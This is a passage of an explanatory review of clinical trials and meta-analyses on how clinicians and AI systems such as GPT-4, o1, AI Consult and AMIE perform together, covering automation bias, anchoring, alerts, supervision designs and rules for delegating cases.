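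The AI in these experiments was mostly older and non-generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October that covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all different from the earlier ones. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. People working with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also had a score for the AI alone, and the human checks of the agents' work were small. Even so, the pattern seen with older AI also appears with generative AI. In exploratory analyses, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

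In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the losses, which is that participants had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions with such feedback. The combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 with feedback and fell short by 0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When people got no feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with a clear loss.

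No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, clinicians might learn to override the AI more selectively during a supervised stage, provided someone tells them how their cases turned out.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* pooled 52 clinical studies and similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, with juniors gaining more than seniors, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone.

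The medical evidence on language models is thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis in npj Digital Medicine, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies in a search through June 28, 2025. Only two could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy. In those two, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have greatly reduced or greatly increased their accuracy.

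Combined scores for diagnosis and management, again from two studies, rose by 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). The prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new study, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model by itself, clinicians using it did not always do better than the model alone. This meta-analysis is too small to settle the question for GPT-4, let alone for the models that have replaced it.

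### GPT-4 and its successor on the same written cases

Emanuel and colleagues cite scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In November and December 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

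Physicians without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%, and those with it had a similar median. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8.

A follow-up trial, run from November 2023 to April 2024, tested decisions about what to do for the patient instead of diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave five cases to 92 physicians. This time GPT-4 helped. Physicians using it averaged 43.0% on the scoring guide, against 35.7% for those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as physicians using it. However, the confidence interval for that difference ran from a 9-point loss to a 7-point gain, so the trial could have missed a sizable benefit or harm from adding a physician.

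Later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, gave both sets of cases to o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. They compared its scores with the earlier results:

| Median score | Physicians, usual resources | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (6 cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
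| Management (5 cases) | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On diagnosis, o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4 was within the margin of error, but on management its score was about double GPT-4's. In the sequel, GPT-4 alone scored about the same as physicians using it, so that result may not hold for newer models. No physicians in this comparison used o1-preview as an assistant, so it is unknown how much of the model's lead they would have kept.

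These percentages measure points awarded by graders, not accuracy, so it would be a mistake to use 92% as *a* in the formula. In the diagnosis trial, graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. In the management trial, they gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones. The scoring may therefore have favored long answers, which language models tend to write.

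The physicians in the diagnosis trial had a chatbot and had to work out what to ask it, so they were not reviewing an AI's decisions either. The AI alone scored 92% when given the whole case and a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. A physician who typed a short question may never have seen the answer that earned that score, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a tool at most once. So the gap between 92% and the physicians' 76% includes both right answers that they rejected and ones that they never saw.

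*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting and anchoring on a first impression. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, used a GPT-4 assistant built to work jointly with physicians. Physicians with the assistant clearly outscored those without AI but still scored below the AI alone.

Together, these trials show that doctors given a chatbot leave much of its ability unused. They are weaker evidence about a supervised stage, in which the AI's decision appears on screen and the clinician approves or changes it. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o came closer to that arrangement, and clinicians in that trial also often didn't act on good advice.

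### Real records from an emergency room

In the *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test on real patients' records, using 76 cases from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, listed the likely diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

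When patients arrived, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%, and o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine cases to two.

Nobody had cleaned up these records for the study. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with "messy real-world data". This weakens the objection that AI outperforms doctors only on cleaned-up cases, but does not remove it, because hospital staff had still decided what to ask, examine and write down. The model's improvement between arrival and admission came from information they had collected.

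The study had no group of physicians working with o1, so it measured the AI's accuracy but not the effect of physicians overriding it. The comparison also relied on only two physicians. Emergency room staff have to decide whom to see first, whom to admit and what to treat immediately, and these decisions can be more urgent than diagnosis. In a separate set of simulated cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than attending physicians or GPT-4 did.

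OpenAI has since replaced o1, and its successors would probably score higher on the same records. But a physician's review adds little if the physician and the model miss the same diagnoses, and a model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* provides some evidence that they don't. It describes an analysis of written cases in which people and AI made systematically different errors. Pooling the diagnoses of several people and several AI models gave the most accurate results.

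That finding is consistent with the poor record of human-AI teams. In the Max Planck study, a fixed rule combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, whereas in most team experiments one person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. Clinicians can know things that would improve the AI's answer but use that knowledge at the wrong times.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's reading

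Radiology provides the most detailed evidence of how that happens. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. For each reading, the radiologists had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave a probability for each finding but could not use the history. The study judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

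The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's predictions. They did better when the predictions were confident and worse when the predictions were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. Two independent readings of 70% would justify about 84%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and the combined estimate should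 stay close to 70%.

According to their model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but cannot by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without it, while counting the same evidence twice can. They conclude that until radiologists can avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

Individual results varied widely around the average. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 140 of the radiologists and found that AI help made some better and others worse. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists' readings less accurate.

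In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) returned to all 227 radiologists with a simpler measure, the share of yes-or-no findings they got right. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, so AI removed about one error in nineteen. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Among those of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their results gained more. This fits the formula, since good overrides depend on knowing when one's own judgment is reliable. These associations do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain.

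In a smaller experiment in May and June 2023, radiologists could consult GPT-4. *The virtual reference radiologist* reports that their top three diagnoses included the right one in 181 of 240 readings without GPT-4 and 188 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Newer and more specialized AI can do better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without a model built for lung tissue, four weeks apart. They were more accurate with the model. Only 32 readings (0.6%) were less accurate with it, and in just 12 of those the pathologist had replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

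The 0.6% counts the times when AI help made pathologists worse than they had been unaided, so it differs from the formula's *u*, which counts the times when pathologists made the AI's answer worse. The trial does provide some evidence about *v*. Pathologists will rarely catch an error that they would have made themselves, and in 81 of the 93 readings where the pathologist's final diagnosis matched a wrong answer from the model, the pathologist had also been wrong without it.

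The 2019 classifier is long out of date, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what radiology AI can do today. Radiologists may still combine AI predictions with their own readings as they did with the classifier, because any AI that reads the same image can lead them to count the same evidence twice. A current system that also reads the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage and use even more of the evidence they use.

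### What written cases leave out

Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial used cases that already contained the history, examination findings and initial test results. They left out simple and very rare cases, and replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions. This is a sensible way to test reasoning, but it leaves out much of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the 92% as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

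As Wachter objected, someone first has to draw the relevant facts out of the patient. A written case can report examination findings, but not everything a doctor would notice, such as how ill someone looks. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their comparison gave physicians and models only text, while clinicians normally also use what they hear and see.

Information may also be missing or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of cases when the record is complete. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have records that lack a fact that would change the answer, and the AI gets all 50 wrong. Its overall accuracy is then 93.1%. A clinician who knows the missing fact for 30 of the 50, and overrides the AI only in those cases, raises accuracy to 96.1%. This clinician spoils almost no right answers because each override is based on a specific fact, not general doubt.

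Studies that give the clinician and the AI the same page of text cannot detect the benefit of a clinician knowing something the AI does not. But this extra knowledge does not by itself justify giving the clinician the final say, because the clinician could enter the missing fact and let the AI answer again. That would use the clinician's knowledge without letting the clinician mistakenly override the AI's other answers. It would not help when the clinician's knowledge is hard to put into words, or when nobody notices that a fact is missing.

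Some decisions may also have no right answer until someone has asked about the patient's preferences. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimeter nodule that doctors find by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, a PET scan may be better for one who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeat imaging may be enough for one with a short life expectancy. An AI could recommend a biopsy for all three and score well on the medical facts. If a doctor changes that recommendation after talking to the patient, a fixed answer key could count the change as an error.

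## How joint workflows catch errors and let them through

An override helps only if the clinician notices that something is wrong. For a joint workflow to catch an error, four things have to happen:

1. The clinician and the AI judge the case independently, so that one can be right where the other is wrong.
2. Someone sees that they disagree before the decision takes effect.
3. That person has a reason to look again, and the time to do it.
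4. That person has the authority to change the decision, and uses it.

These steps apply whether the clinician or the AI made the error. AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, checks the clinician's work, while in a supervised stage the clinician checks the AI's.

According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, and she nearly sent him home. AI Consult detected his raised heart rate and displayed a yellow alert to check his heart, so she could see that its assessment differed from hers and had a specific reason to look again. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, and referred him. Clinicians may ignore yellow alerts, so catching the error depended on Njeri choosing to act on this one.

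A workflow catches an error only if every step works, so it can miss most errors even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of four steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, the workflow catches only 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent judgment | Anchoring: whoever answers second moves toward the first answer |
| Visible disagreement | Nobody reads the second opinion, or the AI misses the problem and shows no alert |
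| Reason to look again | Alert fatigue: after many unhelpful alerts, people start dismissing all of them. Or there is no time to check |
| Authority to change the decision | The clinician defers to the AI's wrong answer, or makes only part of a needed correction |

Automation bias can interfere at any of these steps. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of it, errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the AI missed). Errors of omission are harder to design against because the system has no disagreement to display. A busy clinician may take AI Consult's green check mark as a reason to stop thinking about the case.

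### Who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the AI or the clinician should go first. Seventy US physicians took part between December 16, 2024, and January 24, 2025, and had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring to test ordinary GPT-4. In this trial, the physicians used a GPT-4 system that the researchers had customized with a long prompt rather than by retraining.

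In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before they answered. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered with ordinary resources, then gave the system both the case and their answers. The system could then combine the two views in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the system before they settled on a final answer.

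Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI went first. Both gains over ordinary resources were clear: 6.8 percentage points for clinician-first (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 for AI-first (4.7 to 15). The AI alone had a mean of 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians using it. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

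The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. Anchoring may be part of the reason, since the AI's answers were better than the physicians' on average and being pulled toward them would usually raise a physician's score. The same pull would do harm when the AI was wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong answers to measure this.

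Physicians in the clinician-first group answered twice, so comparing their answers shows what the AI changed. Their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by only one point on a four-point scale.

These figures may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. The study had no separate group without AI, and the 75% baseline comes from the initial answers of physicians in the clinician-first group. Some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

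The trial also found that clinicians' answers anchored the AI. The prompt told the system to analyze each case on its own before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues checked whether it had in a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. In 48% of the clinician-first cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. In the AI-first cases, where the system had seen no physician's answers, its list fully matched a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

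The researchers added this small analysis after seeing the transcripts, but the gap in diagnoses is very large. It means that an AI that agrees with a physician can be partly repeating the physician's own diagnoses. A physician who has missed a blood clot and sees the AI list the same wrong diagnoses has less reason to look again than one who gets no second opinion.

Other language models are also swayed by what users tell them. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Ordinary conversation changed each model's accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly when a simulated patient pushed a wrong diagnosis.

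Models newer than GPT-4 may be better at ignoring the physician's view when told to. It would still be safer to send the AI the case without the physician's answers, save its response, and only then compare the two, because that would work however suggestible the model was.

In 10% of clinician-first cases, the system left out the synthesis altogether, which could leave disagreements hidden. When disagreements did appear, they could be easy to resolve. One physician pointed out that the AI had reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6°F, and the AI corrected itself.

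### When the advice is wrong

A supervised stage depends on clinicians noticing the AI's errors, so the most relevant experiments deliberately give them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

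| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave radiologists some protection, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The study didn't use a real model, so there was none to go out of date. However, few clinics would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the results may not apply to one that is wrong in 1%. Rarer errors would affect fewer patients, but radiologists might be less alert to them.

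Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a real chatbot, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. From June 20 to August 15, 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

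Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice had no errors, it still got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. That would mean these physicians caught, or never adopted, many of the mistakes.

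The trial by Qazi and colleagues does not establish that the effect they report is automation bias, as they call it. Both groups received advice from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether the advice was correct. The result therefore shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, which would probably also be true if the advice came from a colleague or a textbook. To show that physicians erred *because* they relied on a machine, a trial would need a group given the same errors by a human source. It would also need a group given no advice, to show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

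The physicians may also have acted sensibly. Someone who knows that a chatbot is usually right on written cases has little reason to suspect that half of its recommendations contain planted errors.

This objection is right about the label, but the result still isn't reassuring, because the wrong advice reached the final answers of physicians who had been trained to question it. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI should help if physicians trust machines too much, but if they would believe any confident source, the workflow needs an independent check.

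*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The simulation does not show whether the same advice from a person would have done less harm.

But some evidence from real care suggests that physicians do not simply copy the AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial of a chatbot called PreA, compared notes from physicians who had PreA's help with notes from those who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two groups' notes apart, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because accepting an occasional wrong assessment would hardly change the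 overall pattern of notes.

### Giving clinicians a reason to look again

Clinicians can't recheck every case, so they need to know which ones deserve a second look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one way to flag those cases in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Each numerical rating was an average from three language models of different families.

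Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This trial is a fairer test of how physicians handle wrong advice than the earlier one, because both groups received the same errors, but it does not show which cue helped. The ratings also gave physicians new information about each case, so the gain may have come from the other models' opinions rather than greater vigilance. The source of the gain may not matter much to a clinic. However, the three models might miss the same errors as ChatGPT, and the light would then be green for wrong advice.

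An explanation may also give a clinician something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
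|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. A doctor can compare each step with the scan and may find the one that doesn't fit. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the list of five raised the risk of following incorrect advice, even though it looks more like ordinary medical practice. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Its advantage over a bare diagnosis was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds.

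Elsewhere, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it points to something the clinician can quickly check, as when AI Consult prompted Njeri to check the child's heart.

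### What happened to the alerts in Kenya

In the 2025 Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients, and 52 of the 103 clinical officers had AI Consult. Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. By their ratings, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). The AI group's notes were also more complete, as they had been in a 2025 quality-improvement study at the same clinics.

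Care changed less. There was no clear difference in how often patients got the right antibiotics or unnecessary malaria treatment, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. This is possibly because the reviewers judged what clinicians wrote, and AI Consult comments on the same text. A clinician can resolve an alert by documenting the visit better without treating the patient differently.

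Better decisions may also make little difference to patients who would have recovered anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Much of primary care involves conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even meaningful improvements in reasoning may have effects that are very hard to measure.

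The main result looks contradictory. The raw treatment failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the AI. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, in favor of the AI.

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. The trial randomized clinicians, not patients, with only about six clinicians per clinic. The analysis included 1,088 AI-group patients and 401 control patients at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

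A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. AI reduces treatment failure by a quarter in both, but most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where failure is more common:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 fail (3%) | 16 of 400 fail (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

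The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favored the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

Even after adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues' plausible range ran from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

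The alerts show more clearly where the workflow broke down. Most of the 1,000 red alerts that the expert panel reviewed were sound, but the panel rated 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about all 1,000 alerts as not justified. This figure includes decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of sound alerts that clinicians wrongly ignored.

Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified must have involved following the advice fully or in part. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so at least 289 of the 716 must have involved following the advice in part. Partial following was therefore the most common kind of decision that the panel considered unjustified. For example, a clinician might respond to an alert by ordering the missing test but keep an antibiotic that the patient does not need.

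In these cases, the AI had found a problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge a pop-up about it and had full authority to act. The workflow failed at the end, when the clinician made only some of the changes. The trial does not show why. Time is one possibility, because Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Alert fatigue is another. Njeri says the recommendations are seldom wrong but she finds them helpful only about half the time, which would give a clinician some reason to skim them.

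### Physicians supervising AMIE

Trials of Google's AMIE are closer to what a supervised stage would involve, because the AI interviews the patient and a physician checks its work. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025) tested a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. The AI took the history but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note, with diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician later reviewed these alongside the full transcript, edited them and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviewing and drafting. The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or the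 AI.

Reviewers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. But independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Reviewers' edits helped more often when a person had written the draft, improving the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios for early-career physicians and about 17% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with about 7% for the AI. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less to correct.

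Some of the apparent damage may reflect how raters judge notes. Reviewers often shortened the AI's long notes, for example by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could mark the shorter version down even if the medical judgment was the same. Reviewers had also read the AI's finished answer before forming their own, which can anchor their judgment to the AI's.

Reviewers seem to have been better at checking facts than at judging diagnoses. The AI's notes contained invented or misreported details at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the human groups' rate of misremembering. In one case, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes. The transcript was on the screen, so they could compare the note with what the patient had said, but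 they had no similar source for checking which diagnosis was right.

This kind of review also took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text, and reviewers found it demanding. In interviews, some said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient directly. A reviewer who suspects that a fact is missing may be unable to do much about it without asking the patient.

AMIE has since interviewed real patients under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a Boston clinic from April to November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched by video call. The physician had to stop the chat if a patient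 might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the AI, was at risk of clinical harm from the conversation, or asked to stop.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but they added to the conversation three times: to ask about symptoms that might indicate an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Blinded raters judged AMIE and the patients' own clinicians similar in the quality of their diagnoses and the safety of their plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

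The absence of stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group, since staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the supervision or AMIE's information made care safer.

The clinicians who saw the patients afterward were a weaker check than the physician on the video call, who had nothing else to do during the chat. They had a clinic to run, and although they received the transcript and a summary before the visit, in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%) they said they had not had a chance to review either. In those cases, they could not catch errors in AMIE's account before the visit, although they still examined the patient. But having a physician watch every conversation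 saves no physician time, so this form of supervision cannot last long beyond a trial.

### Which designs the evidence favors

The clearest lesson for software is to withhold the clinician's opinion from the AI until the AI has answered. Everett and colleagues found that an instruction in the prompt was not enough to prevent its influence. Whether clinicians should also answer before seeing the AI's opinion depends on the purpose. A clinic whose AI is more accurate than its staff may get better decisions by showing the AI's answer first. In a supervised stage meant to find the AI's faults, clinicians should still answer first.

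Decent evidence also supports placing the two answers side by side with reasons for and against each. Physicians using Everett and colleagues' system gained 7 to 10 points, while those using ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases in an earlier study gained about 2. However, only 8% of the later group had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of the earlier group, so greater experience may explain part of the difference.

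Case-specific warnings helped in one trial and step-by-step reasoning helped in another, but both trials used written cases. In Kenya, automatic alerts improved notes and plans without noticeably lengthening visits. The AMIE studies suggest giving reviewers the original transcript, a way to contact the patient and dedicated review time.

Clinicians might follow more of a good alert if the software listed each recommended change separately and asked for a reason when they skipped one, but these trials didn't test either feature. Both could also add to alert fatigue. The experiments with wrong advice planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases, so they can't show whether clinicians would stay alert for errors that occur in 1% of cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies use fixed written cases, not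 consultations in which information is still coming in.

A larger trial of AMIE is under way. In February 2026, Google and Included Health, a telemedicine company, announced a nationwide randomized study of conversational AI in virtual care (American Hospital Association, *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI*, 2026). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. Comparing care with and without the AI can show whether the whole arrangement helps patients, but researchers would also have to randomize the kind of supervision to measure how much the physician's check contributes.

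## Letting the AI decide some cases alone

Reviewing every AI decision takes clinicians' time and can make an accurate AI's results worse. Delegation avoids both problems for some cases by letting the AI decide them alone under a stated rule. Clinicians still shape the results by writing the rule and auditing what happens under it.

Delegating some cases to an AI can make sense even if it is no better than clinicians overall. For example, an AI that misreads unusual chest X-rays may still be very reliable at recognizing plainly normal ones.

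### A rule for dividing the cases

For a case *x*, the AI should decide alone when

*L*(AI, *x*) < *L*(clinician, *x*) + *c*(*x*)

*L* is the expected loss, which is the chance of each possible error multiplied by the harm it would do. The last term, *c*, is the value of the clinician's time in the same units. Suppose missing a fracture does 100 units of harm, and on a given X-ray the AI has a 0.4% chance of missing one and a radiologist 0.2%. Their expected losses are 0.4 and 0.2. If the radiologist's time is worth 0.3 units, the AI should decide, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.3. If the time is worth only 0.1, the radiologist should decide. A hospital with a long queue may therefore reasonably delegate to a slightly less accurate AI, but someone has to decide what a radiologist's time is worth.

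If time doesn't matter and all errors are equally bad, the rule simplifies to giving each case to the AI or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that no other rule makes fewer errors. The hard part is estimating which is more likely to be right about a new patient. "Learning to defer" methods estimate this from old cases, each paired with the right answer and the answer an expert gave.

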